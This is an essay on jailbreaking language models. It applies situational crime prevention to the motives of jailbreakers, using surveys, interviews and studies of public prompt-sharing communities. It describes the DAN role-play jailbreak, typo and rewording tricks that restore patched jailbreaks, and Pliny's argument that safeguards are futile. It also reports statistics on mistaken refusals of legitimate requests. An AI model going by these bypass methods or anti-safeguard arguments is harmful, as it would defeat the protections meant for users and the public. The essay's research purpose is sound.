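# Who jailbreaks language models, and what situational crime prevention suggests

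## Jailbreaking and situational crime prevention: the basic ideas

Jailbreaking is the practice of getting a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to produce output that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A jailbreak is the input or procedure that achieves this. People jailbreak models out of curiosity, for money, to hurt someone, or because they think the model should never have refused. The companies that run the models try to make jailbreaks harder to find and less useful, but it is an open question whether this stops people or sends them to a different model. Criminologists have argued for more than forty years over a similar question about using situational crime prevention against burglary, vandalism and car theft. This approach means reducing an offence by changing the immediate circumstances in which people commit it, rather than changing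 the people themselves.

### How a model comes to refuse

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a request, sometimes with a reason or a safer alternative. It can result from up to three layers of safeguards, which are any measures a provider uses to prevent prohibited output.

Refusal training happens before anyone uses the model. The developer further trains a model that can already produce text on requests it should turn down, rewarding replies that decline. This creates a tendency to refuse that is spread across the model's parameters (or "weights"), the billions of numbers that determine its output. The model contains no list of forbidden topics, so rewording a refused request in an odd way can get an answer. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026), a case study of AI-assisted surveillance, cites two explanations from earlier research. A model's ability to carry out a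 task can conflict with the constraint against doing so, and safety training sometimes fails to carry over to areas where the model is capable.

Many providers add classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs or outputs and block those they classify as prohibited. A prompt that defeats the refusal training may therefore still fail. Providers also use account enforcement, which means they keep records of use, may ask for proof of identity, and can warn, suspend or ban users. Enforcement seldom prevents a user's first prohibited answer, but it makes later ones less likely, provided that a banned user cannot open a new account easily.

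Anyone can download the weights, or parameters, of an open-weight model and run or alter them without the developer's supervision. Someone who runs such a model at home has no account to lose, and no classifier screens the conversation unless they install one. Refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the download, and the user can undo it. MITRE's *LLM Jailbreak*, an entry in an American research organisation's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, counts modifying a model's weights as jailbreaking, along with clever prompting, and notes that people share the resulting "uncensored" models in public registries. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals take up generative AI, cites research that finds open-weight models less effectively guarded and more prone to abuse.

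### Prompt injection and ordinary prompting

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Suppose an AI assistant reads a user's email, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the assistant follows it, the user is the victim of a prompt injection by a third party. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", complained that people were using it to mean jailbreaking. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces Willison's definitions, in which prompt injection works by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt written by an application's developer, while jailbreaking tries to subvert the model's own safety filters.

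Prompt injection and jailbreaking also call for different remedies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre regards language models as "inherently confusable", so its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* advises designers to put fixed limits on what the surrounding system can do. Such limits protect an inbox, but they do little about a jailbreak in which the answer itself is the prohibited content.

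The line between jailbreaking and ordinary prompting is not always clear. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses of a medicine, is refused, and then gets an answer by explaining the job has not jailbroken the model if the developer meant it to answer nurses. Someone who gets the answer with the same words but is lying about being a nurse has. Harmful use also doesn't always involve a jailbreak. A fraudster who wants a polite business letter can just ask for one, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* predicts that some criminals will use models only for the innocuous parts of their business, in ways that arouse no suspicion.

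### Breaking the rules and breaking the law

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* describes jailbreaks as drawing out responses that violate usage policies. Companies write those policies, so jailbreaking usually breaks terms of service rather than the law. The law generally applies to what the person asks for or does next, as with fraud, hacking or sexual images of children. A theory of crime applied to jailbreaking therefore covers rule-breaking that is only partly criminal.

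Despite its name, situational crime prevention also applies to people few would call criminals. Ronald Clarke, the criminologist who did most to develop the theory, drew no hard line between criminals and everyone else in *Situational Crime Prevention* (Clarke, 1997), because he thought all people have some probability of offending in the right circumstances. In *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, Cornish and Clarke (2003) used the term "mundane offenders" for basically law-abiding people who pad their expenses, speed, or pretend to forget to return library books. Most people who coax a rude joke out of a chatbot would fit that description.

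The penalty carries over less well from crime to jailbreaking. A user who has only broken a usage policy risks losing an account, whereas a burglar risks prison. Any finding about crime that depends on fear of arrest therefore applies less strongly to jailbreaking.

### Opportunity, choice and the single offence

Situational crime prevention grew out of work in the 1960s and 1970s at the Home Office Research Unit, the British government's criminological research department. Researchers there studied young offenders in hostels and training schools, and found that whether a boy ran away or reoffended during his stay seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. In *Situational crime prevention*, Clarke (1980) argued that criminology had been preoccupied with criminal dispositions, and that prevention would do better to start from the choices offenders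 make. The conventional view was that physical obstacles merely suppress an impulse, which will come out on some other occasion, perhaps in a more harmful form. People who say that a user blocked by one model will just open another make the same objection.

Situational crime prevention assumes that offenders are rational in a modest sense. They want something, and they weigh the effort, risk and reward of getting it through a particular crime, often in haste and with poor information. Cornish and Clarke divide the process into two sets of decisions. Over a longer period, and mostly away from the scene, a person becomes ready to commit a certain kind of offence. Then, at the scene, the person decides whether and how to commit it. Situational prevention normally takes the readiness as given and focuses on what happens at the scene. Cornish and Clarke acknowledge that this is a simplification,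 a "good-enough" theory for people who have to do something practical.

The method is therefore to analyse one specific offence at a time, and even "burglary" is too broad. Clarke's 1997 book describes a British city where burglars after cash or jewellery mostly went on foot to older houses near the centre, while burglars after televisions and video recorders drove to newer suburbs, because they needed a car to carry the goods and somewhere discreet to park it. Better security and surveillance at the point of entry suited the inner-city burglaries. For the suburban ones, the researchers proposed making the parking places and roadways easier for residents to watch.

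"Jailbreaking" is a broad category. Someone coaxing explicit fiction from a companion chatbot can tolerate a clumsy paragraph, but someone seeking malware needs code that runs. A safeguard designed to stop one of them may do little to stop the other.

### The five mechanisms

Clarke's classification of preventive techniques began with effort, risk and reward, and the 1997 edition added techniques that remove excuses. Provocation became the fifth heading in 2003, in response to the psychologist Richard Wortley, who had argued that situations can supply the motive for an offence as well as the opportunity. The revised scheme had 25 techniques. The everyday examples below come from EBSCO's encyclopaedia entry *Crime prevention* (2023); the jailbreaking examples illustrate the same mechanisms.

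| Mechanism | Everyday example | Jailbreaking example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise effort | Steering-column locks on cars | The provider blocks a published jailbreak, so users must find another |
| Raise risk | Visible security cameras | The provider ties accounts to a checked identity and suspends those that keep making prohibited requests |
| Reduce reward | Taking valuables out of a locked car | A classifier cuts the answer off before the useful detail |
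| Reduce provocation | Repairing vandalism quickly, to discourage imitation | The developer retrains the model to answer harmless questions that it used to refuse |
| Remove excuses | Signs that spell out the law and the consequences | The refusal states the rule and points to approved access, a scheme that relaxes some refusals for users whose identity or purpose the provider has checked |

Cornish and Clarke give the five strategies unequal weight. They argue that effort, risk and reward matter to every offender, while removing excuses works mainly on people who have scruples. Reducing provocation, in their view, works mainly on people who are already primed to react or who cannot get away from the irritant, especially prisoners. A chatbot user can get away by closing the window. But Wortley's list of provocations includes frustration at a lack of options and at failures of equipment and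 services, and a chatbot's refusal of a harmless question fits that description.

Wortley also thought that obtrusive measures could backfire. Locks, screens and dictatorial notices might challenge a committed offender to try harder, or to go elsewhere. Cornish and Clarke replied that many opportunity-reducing measures are unobtrusive, but they accepted that some do provoke offenders. The worry seems more serious for jailbreaking than for bank screens, because some jailbreakers treat a safeguard as a puzzle.

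It can also be hard to tell which mechanism made a measure effective. A suspension notice makes it riskier for a user to carry on and removes the excuse of not knowing the rule. If the user then stops, either effect could be the reason.

### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

Displacement occurs when an offence blocked in one form reappears in another. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists five forms of it, and adds a disputed sixth:

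- Temporal displacement is a change of time, as when a pickpocket waits for the police patrol to finish, an example from the European Crime Prevention Network, EUCPN (2022).
- Spatial displacement is a change of place: a street drug market moves from a residential area to a remote one.
- Target displacement is a change of victim or object, and EUCPN imagines pickpockets who turn from students to the elderly after universities run a campaign against them.
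- Tactical displacement is a change of method; a burglar who meets a better lock breaks a window.
- Offence displacement is a switch to another kind of crime, such as from robbery to petty theft.
- Offender displacement brings in a new person, as when a rival takes over the corner of an arrested drug dealer.

The Center prefers to call the last of these "replacement", because no offender has adapted. Whatever it is called, removing one seller leaves the customers in place, so another seller can take over.

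Displacement can be partial. In the Center's example, a measure prevents 100 crimes in one area and 50 more then occur in a neighbouring one, which still leaves 50 fewer overall. Displacement can even be an improvement, such as a move from robbery to petty theft, and is then called "benign". It is called "malign" when offenders move to more serious crimes or more vulnerable victims.

How likely displacement is depends on the alternatives. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, coined the phrase "choice-structuring properties" for the opportunities, costs and benefits particular to each kind of crime. On this reasoning, offenders switch when another option offers roughly the same benefits without much more risk or effort, and give up when none does. This may be why evaluators have generally found less displacement than critics expected. Similarly, a blocked jailbreaker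 is likely to switch models if another is about as good and about as easy to get an answer from.

Preventive measures can also reduce offences that they did not directly target. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, named this effect diffusion of benefits. In their clearest example, the operator of a fleet of 80 double-decker buses in the north of England put working cameras on two buses and dummy cameras on three more. Vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet, apparently because the children responsible did not know which buses could record them. Clarke and Weisburd call this deterrence, since it depends on an exaggerated fear of being caught. They distinguish it from discouragement, in which the crime no longer seems worth the trouble. For example, on one British housing estate, removing coin-fed gas and electricity meters from homes that had already been burgled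 also cut the risk for the other homes, because burglars could no longer count on finding a meter full of cash.

### Four motives

People may jailbreak language models out of curiosity, for profit, to cause harm, or because they object to refusals. Situational crime prevention theory gives some reason to expect each motive to respond to a different preventive mechanism.

People who jailbreak models out of curiosity enjoy getting a jailbreak to work and showing it to others. They may also enjoy the extra effort, so making jailbreaking harder is an unreliable way to deter them. Reducing the reward looks more promising, because they have little to show others if a jailbreak stops working the day after someone posts it or produces only bland output.

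A jailbreak service sells access to a jailbroken or unrestricted model, often one built on someone else's model. Each time the provider blocks the method behind the service, the seller has to find another while customers complain. Because sellers think about costs, making jailbreaking take more effort should deter them more than other groups. The effect should be stronger still where sellers have no universal jailbreak (one method that works across many prohibited requests) and must solve each kind of request separately.

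People who intend harm come closest to what Cornish and Clarke call the anti-social predator, who has few scruples, so a notice that appeals to conscience is unlikely to have much effect. Effort and reward matter to such people, but risk may matter most, because someone planning a fraud or an attack has far more to lose than a hobbyist if a record links their name to a request. Risk is a weaker deterrent when they run an open-weight model on a private computer, because no provider has a record of what they asked.

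Other users think the model was wrong to refuse them, such as a novelist writing a violent plot or a security researcher testing a client's network. Reducing mistaken refusals would remove the provocation, and offering approved access would remove the excuse for bypassing the remaining refusals. Adding obstacles could easily confirm these users' sense that they are being treated unfairly.

These pairings are predictions, and Cornish and Clarke would probably have been wary of them. They chose not to tie their 25 techniques to types of offender because situational prevention has to work on an "unidentified offender". A provider is in much the same position because it sees the prompt but not the motive, and one person may well have two motives at once. How much any single mechanism could achieve depends on how many people jailbreak for each reason.

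## What people say when asked: surveys and interviews

To learn why people jailbreak language models, researchers have surveyed ordinary chatbot users in Britain and interviewed enthusiasts at length. Journalists and podcasters have also interviewed Pliny the Liberator, a prolific jailbreaker who objects to refusals on principle. Almost everyone who answered had reasons they were comfortable describing, so these sources contain much more about curiosity and objection to refusals than about profit or harm.

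### A survey of weekly users in Britain

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) measured how often ordinary people use chatbots in ways that worry security researchers, such as uploading files they did not create, sharing passwords or jailbreaking. In June and July 2024, Grosse and Ebert screened 3,270 British adults on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The sample closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,166 (36%) used a chatbot at least weekly, and 1,043 of them completed the main questionnaire. Grosse and Ebert dropped 137 who failed a quality check, finished implausibly fast or turned out not to use chatbots. That left 906 people, almost all of whom used ChatGPT.

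The researchers expected that many people would jailbreak without knowing the word, so their questions didn't use it. They first asked whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused to give an answer or do a task. They then asked those who said yes whether they had ever tried to make the chatbot "output something it intentionally refused to at first". The possible answers were "Yes, frequently", "Yes, once", "No, never" and "I am not sure", with no option between once and frequently.

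This wording covers more than jailbreaking in the strict sense. It includes failed attempts and people who merely reworded a clumsy question. A nurse who was refused, explained their job and then got a proper answer would also have said yes. But people who pasted in a ready-made jailbreak from the start, and so never saw a refusal, were not asked the question.

A chatbot had never refused 483 of the respondents. It had refused 186 of them once and 165 several times, which makes 351 people who had met a refusal. Of those, 107 had not tried to get round it, 114 had tried once and 117 had tried more often. That makes 231 people who had tried, a number that Grosse and Ebert variously describe as a fourth, 28% and nearly a third of their sample. The percentage depends on the group used as the base:

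| Group | People in it | Share who had tried to get round a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| All weekly users in the final sample | 906 | 25% |
| Those with a recorded answer about refusals | 834 | 28% |
| Those who had ever met a refusal | 351 | 66% |

Grosse and Ebert do not explain why 72 people are missing from the answers about refusals, but the gap makes little difference to the result. Since 36% of the screened adults were weekly users, the 231 represent about 9% of British adults, not counting people who use chatbots less often.

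The 66% is the most useful figure for prevention. Most weekly users had never been refused, so they had nothing to get round, but those who had been refused usually tried again. The overall rate therefore depends partly on how often models refuse. If a provider made its chatbot refuse more requests, more people would probably try to get round the refusals, even if their motives stayed the same.

The survey also provides a rough test of whether stating the rules deters people. Of the 351 respondents who had met a refusal, 199 said they noticed it because the chatbot displayed its policy or terms of use. The totals imply that at least 79 of those 199 also tried to get round a refusal, though not necessarily on the same occasion, so a notice alone does not stop everyone. Some others may have given up because of the notice, but the published counts do not show how many.

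### Motives in the survey

Grosse and Ebert asked the 231 people who had tried jailbreaking why they did it, and allowed more than one answer. The most common motive was exploring the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries (129 people), followed by fun or entertainment (121) and obtaining information (120). The paper gives these numbers as shares of all 906 users, which makes each motive look rare, at 13% or 14%. Among the 231 who had tried, the shares are 56%, 52% and 52%.

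Many people had mixed motives, with 65 naming two and 38 naming all three. (The paper says 191 named only one, but its other totals add up only if the number was 126.) Clarke's advice to analyse one specific offence at a time is hard to follow here because the same person may be playing and looking for an answer in the same conversation.

Men were about twice as likely as women to have tried jailbreaking (168 of 520 men, or 32%, compared with 60 of 380 women, or 16%). Women named entertainment least often and men named information least often, but chance could explain those differences. People who rated themselves as skilled with chatbots had tried more often, as had both the newest and the longest-standing users, while age made no reliable difference. But Grosse and Ebert's statistical model combining these characteristics could not predict who would jailbreak, and the gender gap remains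 unexplained.

### The answers people could choose from

These answers don't show how many people jailbreak models to hurt someone or make money, because the survey listed neither motive. Its options were fun, information, exploration and "Other", so a fraudster would have had to choose "Other" and volunteer the motive in a text box.

Two people gave reasons of their own. One was writing a book with the chatbot's help and wanted a gory scene. The other said that the chatbot had misinterpreted the request and that "I was doing nothing wrong". Both were objecting to what they saw as a mistaken refusal, a reason that was also missing from the list.

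Grosse and Ebert first listed two motives, then added a third, testing boundaries, after volunteers who tried out a draft suggested it. The added motive drew more answers than either of the original two. Another option, such as "the refusal was wrong" or "I needed it for my job", might have drawn just as many.

"To obtain desired information" is also a very broad answer. It fits someone checking whether two medicines are safe together as well as someone seeking instructions for a weapon. Grosse and Ebert suggest that it could reflect, among other things, deliberate limits on what the chatbot will provide, poor performance, or frustration with a product that is hard to use.

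They also wonder whether "exploring a new technology" would be a better name than "jailbreaking" in most cases. They suggest that providers need not defend strictly against some of it, and could offer a clearly labelled experimental mode with looser constraints. In situational crime prevention terms, this mode would reduce provocation and remove an excuse. It might well satisfy people who were exploring or having fun. But people with a harmful purpose could switch it on too, and the survey doesn't estimate how many of them there are.

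### Newer studies of refusals

Models have changed a lot since summer 2024. Some newer studies look at how people experience refusals, which is relevant to the idea that a refusal can provoke a jailbreak.

In a survey reported in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026), 63 of 95 respondents (66.3%) said that a model had refused a request they considered legitimate. In the British survey, only 42% of those who answered had ever encountered a refusal of any kind. The samples are too different, and the newer one too small, to conclude that mistaken refusals have become more common. Still, the result suggests that many people feel they have been refused unfairly.

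The researchers also asked these respondents whether a model should answer seven requests that sound innocent but could equally serve a bad purpose. In one, somebody asks about common gaslighting tactics (ways of making a person doubt their own memory or judgement) to check whether someone is manipulating them. In another, somebody asks for common scam techniques to find out whether their parents have fallen for one. Because a manipulator or scammer could send the same words, a provider that keeps reducing mistaken refusals will eventually help some of the people it meant to refuse.

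The way a model refuses also seems to matter. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of users' reactions to chatbot safeguards, found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. The type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in people's ethical judgements, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. This fits Wortley's point that frustration can supply a motive. It also suggests that a provider could reduce frustration by changing how its model declines, without permitting anything new. Irritation doesn't always lead to a jailbreak, though, and the link between them still needs testing.

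*Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of refusals in conversations about mental health, surveyed 53 people in August 2025, including ordinary users and mental health professionals. Users who had met a refusal were asked to describe the context, what they had intended, the reply they got and how they felt about it. Asking the same questions of people who then got around the refusal would help separate those who thought the model had made a mistake from those who were enjoying the challenge.

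### Interviews with enthusiasts

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attack language models as a pastime or a profession. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions and demonstrations, mainly on Twitter, Slack and Discord, and asked each interviewee to suggest others.

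The participants included professors, software engineers, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester (someone who attacks computer systems with the owner's permission) and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked for Microsoft or Google. The programmer Simon Willison is among those the paper thanks by name. Nearly all were men, partly because only four of the twelve women and other non-male practitioners the researchers approached agreed to take part.

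The interviews lasted just under an hour on average, and the researchers asked interviewees to share their screens and attack a model while explaining what they were doing. The researchers used grounded theory, which means they built categories from what people told them instead of testing a hypothesis. One interviewee joined the two original researchers in analysing the material, which added useful knowledge but made the study less independent of the community it describes.

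Most interviewees did this in their own time, and their main motives were intrinsic, meaning that they found the activity rewarding in itself. One replied, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Another described starting with an idle question about what a model would do and getting "trapped for an hour or two" in trial and error. Unexpected output was part of the pleasure. One man failed to get the fight scene he wanted between two fictional characters, but was delighted when the model had them discuss their feelings and hug.

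Inie and colleagues also count concern about harm as an intrinsic motive. Many interviewees thought someone had to expose the models' weaknesses publicly. One wanted to stop OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and everyone else from believing that the company had its models under control. People with this motive break the provider's rules to show that the safeguards are too weak, unlike a novelist who breaks them because overly strict safeguards blocked a plot.

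Interviewees also had extrinsic motives, meaning rewards outside the activity itself. Some worked in professional teams or in research. One hoped that "somebody" would "hire me to do this", and another wanted to keep up with a changing field to stay employable. Many mentioned social credit. One had reached about 100,000 people with a post in which ChatGPT rewrote a rap song in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*. Money came up in the form of wages and career prospects, and nobody described selling jailbreaks to customers.

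This evidence gives some support to the prediction that requiring more effort will not reliably deter curious people. Most non-professionals spent between fifteen minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they meant to write about it. They saw methods stop working from one week to the next but stayed confident that they would find others. When asked whether any model would misbehave under enough provocation, a member of a professional team could not remember a failure. But success was close to certain at the time, and the same people might lose interest in a model that took weeks to break.

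Reducing the reward may work better. Interviewees enjoyed output that was surprising, funny or worth showing to others, and some complained that newer safeguards made models dull. One called the result an "incurable LinkedIn brain condition". A provider could discourage some hobbyists with bland replies, but everyone else would get them too.

The interviews also show why a provider can't infer a user's motive from the request. Enthusiasts set themselves challenges, such as getting a model to explain how to make methamphetamine, suggest crimes, or describe how to raise the dead. One interviewee gave such challenges to friends and family. People playing this game want the drug recipe only as proof that they succeeded, but a drug maker might send the same request.

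Several interviewees doubted that offensive output does much harm. When a private chatbot says something rude and only the person who provoked it sees the result, one said, "who cares, right?" The same interviewee strongly disapproved of tricking a chatbot on social media into insulting strangers. Cornish and Clarke thought that removing excuses works mainly on people with scruples, such as this interviewee. A refusal that truthfully explains who could get hurt might therefore persuade this kind of user.

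### Why "non-malicious" proves little

Interviewees used more than twenty different terms for what they were doing, and only two called it jailbreaking. Inie and colleagues settled on "LLM red teaming", after the military term for playing the enemy to find weaknesses in one's own side. They define it by five features: it seeks out limits, is non-malicious, is done by hand, depends on a community, and involves what they call an alchemist mindset, in which people try combinations without knowing why they work.

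The word "non-malicious" reflects what the interviewees said about themselves. None expressed interest in doing harm or breaking the law. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to tell them about illegal activity. They add that they studied the open sharing of methods, so anyone who kept their methods secret would fall outside the definition of red teaming. They also accept that people can jailbreak with good or bad intentions.

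Inie and colleagues recruited from people who published their attacks, most of whom had no reason to hide, and made the absence of malice part of their definition of red teaming. The definition is reasonable, but the study can't serve as evidence that jailbreakers are harmless, because either step would have left out most offenders, however many there were. Similarly, a researcher who defined "recreational lock-picking" as opening locks without intending to steal, and interviewed people who posted videos of themselves doing it, would find no burglars and learn nothing about how many skilled lock-pickers are burglars.

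The study shows that people jailbreak for fun, out of curiosity and out of concern, and that some put a lot of unpaid time into it. The researchers did not try to establish proportions, and the study does not provide them. They mostly avoided exact numbers and used "most" for more than 14 people, "many" or "several" for 7 to 13, and "some" for 4 to 6. In their view, even one person doing something a certain way shows that it can be done that way.

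Skill does not neatly separate enthusiasts from everyone else either. Inie and colleagues cite a 92-participant study by Yu and colleagues in which people without specialist training managed to jailbreak models, although those who thought they knew more about jailbreaking tended to do better. People whom the interviewers would never have met can therefore take up jailbreaking too.

### Pliny the Liberator and the case against refusals

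Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, publishes jailbreaks under a pseudonym. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, then its most capable model. Pliny posted a jailbreak for it within about four hours, according to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024). The jailbreak let users get outputs such as explicit song lyrics or an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray.

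In the interview, Pliny gave both personal and political reasons for jailbreaking. Pliny intensely disliked being told no, which would "light a fire in my belly", and each new jailbreak felt like a victory over the researchers and resources on the other side. Politically, Pliny wanted to show people what AI can really do and persuade them that safeguards are "relatively fruitless endeavors". Pliny also argued that jailbreaks release useful output, such as humour and medical or financial analysis, and that taking the "chains" off AI would make a future conflict between humans and sentient machines less likely.

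The personal reason may matter more for situational prevention. Pliny describes the defiance that Wortley thought obtrusive measures could provoke. Better-worded refusals are unlikely to satisfy someone who is defying the prohibition itself.

Pliny also built a community on the Discord server BASI PROMPT1NG, which opened in May 2023 for a handful of Twitter friends who set one another challenges. By December 2025 it had 40,000 members, according to *Jailbreaking AGI*, Latent Space's notes to a podcast with Pliny and a colleague called John V. Most of these members may only read, since joining takes little commitment. Pliny and John V also lead BT6, a group of 28 hackers who choose new members for skill and integrity.

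In 2024 Pliny earned money from contract work that included some red teaming. Pliny said AI companies had been in touch and were impressed, but knew of no government or private contractor that had offered to buy jailbreaks. By the time of the podcast, Pliny and John V had turned down corporate work, and Pliny had sat out a $30,000 Anthropic challenge. They wanted the data from such exercises to be open to everyone, and complained of software faults, poor judging and changing rules.

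Turning down money is better evidence of principle than a statement in an interview. Pliny's refusal isn't conclusive, because a reputation for independence is valuable to anyone with a following, and the Latent Space account comes from the guests themselves. Even so, a bigger bounty probably wouldn't have persuaded Pliny without a promise to publish the data.

Pliny and John V argue against guardrails, which they regard as "security theater" that makes models less capable without making anyone safer. They think restricting the leading models is futile when open-weight models are close behind, and they say real safety work happens in the physical world.

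Whether safeguards are futile depends on who they are meant to stop. A casual user working alone might never find a jailbreak that took an expert four hours. About half of the British users who had tried to get round a refusal had done so only once, which doesn't suggest great determination. But once the expert publishes the method, the casual user only has to copy it, so safeguards keep stopping casual users only if nobody shares a working jailbreak or the provider blocks it quickly. Pliny told VentureBeat that none of the published jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that a few retries or changed words would make them work again. In the same interview, however, Pliny named some models as the hardest to jailbreak, including those with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation, so even for an expert, some safeguards took more effort to get round than others.

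The point about open-weight models is a prediction of displacement, and it will not hold equally for everyone. An enthusiast with a powerful computer may switch easily, while someone with only a phone and a free ChatGPT account may not bother.

The argument about the physical world is stronger for some offences than for others. Someone who wants to make a poison still has to obtain the ingredients, and a shop or a regulator can intervene. Fraud, malware and fake sexual images can go from the model to the victim without a physical step. Where an offence does have a physical step, a society can control the instructions as well as the ingredients.

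Pliny calls publishing jailbreaks a public service because it helps companies find and patch harmful weaknesses. But if guardrails are as fruitless as Pliny says and patches never hold, publication can't make models much safer this way. It could still make the public more sceptical of companies' promises, which the interviewee who worried about Altman also wanted.

Publishing jailbreaks can even work against the goal of wider access. *Anthropic Pulls Claude Fable and Mythos AI Models After Feds Claim Jailbreak* (Reed, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and another model in June 2026, after the US government learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5 and restricted who could use the two models.

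Approved access would probably do little to change Pliny's mind, since Pliny wants refusals relaxed for everybody. Reducing mistaken refusals might matter more. It would give other users, especially those who only wanted help with a medical question or a song, less reason to sympathise with committed opponents like Pliny, even though it would not win over the opponents themselves.

### What self-report can show about motive

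Self-report is good at showing that a motive exists but much worse at showing that it is rare, especially when people have reason to hide it. If one weekly user in a thousand jailbreaks a model to commit a crime, about 40% of random samples of 906 weekly users would include no such person. Britain has more than 50 million adults, and if 36% of them use chatbots every week, one in a thousand would be about 18,000 people. A survey could easily miss a group of that size even if everyone answered honestly.

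People can also be wrong about their own history. Pliny told VentureBeat in 2024 that the jailbreaking had begun about nine months earlier, or August 2023 at the earliest, but VentureBeat dates the founding of Pliny's Discord server for jailbreakers to May 2023. The discrepancy is minor, but people's accounts of why they started are harder to check than the date. Someone who began for fun and later came to believe in a cause may sincerely remember the cause as the reason.

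Grosse and Ebert suggest studying public collections of chatbot conversations alongside surveys, which would help researchers compare what people say with what they do. The conversations would show whether someone who claims to be curious stops once the model complies or goes on to ask for practical details. They would not show what the person did after the conversation ended.

The British survey offers some evidence on displacement, although Grosse and Ebert did not ask whether users switched chatbots after a refusal. They report that only 43 of their 906 users relied on a single chatbot. That figure is hard to reconcile with the modest numbers they give for ChatGPT's rivals, but 840 people used ChatGPT and 322 used Microsoft's Copilot, so at least 256 must have used both. More than a quarter of the sample therefore had a second chatbot available if the first one refused.

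## Public jailbreak communities, studied through their posts and prompts

Public forums hold a record of what jailbreakers did, written before any researcher asked them about it. The most detailed study covers ChatGPT's first year, when people shared jailbreaks openly on Reddit, on the chat platform Discord and on websites that collect prompts. Later studies cover some of what it left out, but none seems to have measured what happened after Reddit banned its main jailbreak forum in December 2025.

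### The prompts of 2023

The best-known early jailbreak, DAN (short for "Do Anything Now"), asked ChatGPT to play a character without rules. According to the Garbage Day newsletter article *Redditors Created A System For Threatening ChatGPT*, one Reddit user came up with it in December 2022. The Reddit forum r/ChatGPT then became something like a crowdsourced project for getting the chatbot to misbehave.

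Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected prompts that people shared between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from three subreddits, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing datasets. The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by labels users had added, such as a "Jailbreak" tag. Of the 15,140 prompts, 1,405 (9%) were jailbreaks, with 509 from websites, 469 from Discord, 425 from Reddit and 2 from the datasets. Three people checked a random sample of 400 prompts and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks.

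The 9% figure comes from places where people share prompts, including some places devoted to jailbreaking. Jailbreaks are probably much rarer in ordinary use. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.3%, among about 19,700 prompts from *WildChat* (2024), a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The researchers read only the prompts that drew toxic replies from another model, so they may have missed some jailbreaks.

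Many of the 1,405 jailbreaks were edited copies of one another. To group them, Shen and colleagues compared every pair by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They linked pairs with a similarity score above 0.5, then used a standard algorithm to find tightly linked groups. It found 131, which they call "communities" although they are groups of similar texts, not of people.

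About nine in ten of these groups contained fewer than nine prompts. In these small groups, an average of two accounts shared the prompts over 42 days. The 11 largest groups averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people spread a jailbreak more widely once they know it works. That is plausible, but a group with more prompts will tend to cover a longer period anyway.

### Regulars and one-time contributors

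In all, 803 accounts shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 (79%) did so only once. Only 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most prolific account, on Discord, refined and shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days and moved quickly from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Those 28 regulars therefore supplied about 250 jailbreaks, less than a fifth of the total. The one-time contributors supplied about 45%, if each posted a single prompt. Banning every regular would have left most of the collection in place. (Accounts are also an imperfect guide to authorship, since people can repost someone else's work or use several names.)

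Far more people read jailbreaks than post them. The subreddit r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members in 2023, but Shen and colleagues found jailbreaks from only 183 accounts there, or 1.4% of the membership. JailbreakChat, a website for sharing jailbreaks, made copying them easier. Fortune (2023) reported that visitors could try other people's prompts and vote them up or down based on how well they worked.

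This pattern may reflect how people use Reddit more than anything specific to jailbreaking. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which covers posts of every kind on the largest ChatGPT subreddit, counted 89,346 accounts that had posted, with a median of one post each. Only 32 accounts had posted more than 50 times, and the number of posts did not grow as the subreddit gained subscribers.

### How long jailbreaks lasted

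The DAN family first appears in the 2023 collection on 8 January. Variants reached other subreddits and Discord about a month later, and people kept sharing them until October. Shen and colleagues think the sharing may have stopped because OpenAI repeatedly patched its models against them.

The researchers also tested how well such patches worked. They combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups with 390 questions that OpenAI's policies prohibited, and tried them on three successive versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% on the March 2023 version and 67% on the June version, but only 10% on the November one. The November version refused even to add one and one when the question came with a blocked jailbreak, so OpenAI had apparently made it recognise the jailbreaks themselves.

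Small changes restored much of the jailbreaks' effectiveness. The best jailbreak's success rate had fallen from almost 100% to 48%, but rose to 86% when the researchers added typing errors to a tenth of its words. Reworded jailbreaks typically needed fewer than ten attempts to beat their earlier success rate. OpenAI has long since replaced these models, but the result shows that a patch can stop people who paste in a jailbreak unchanged without stopping those who edit it.

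### The move to websites

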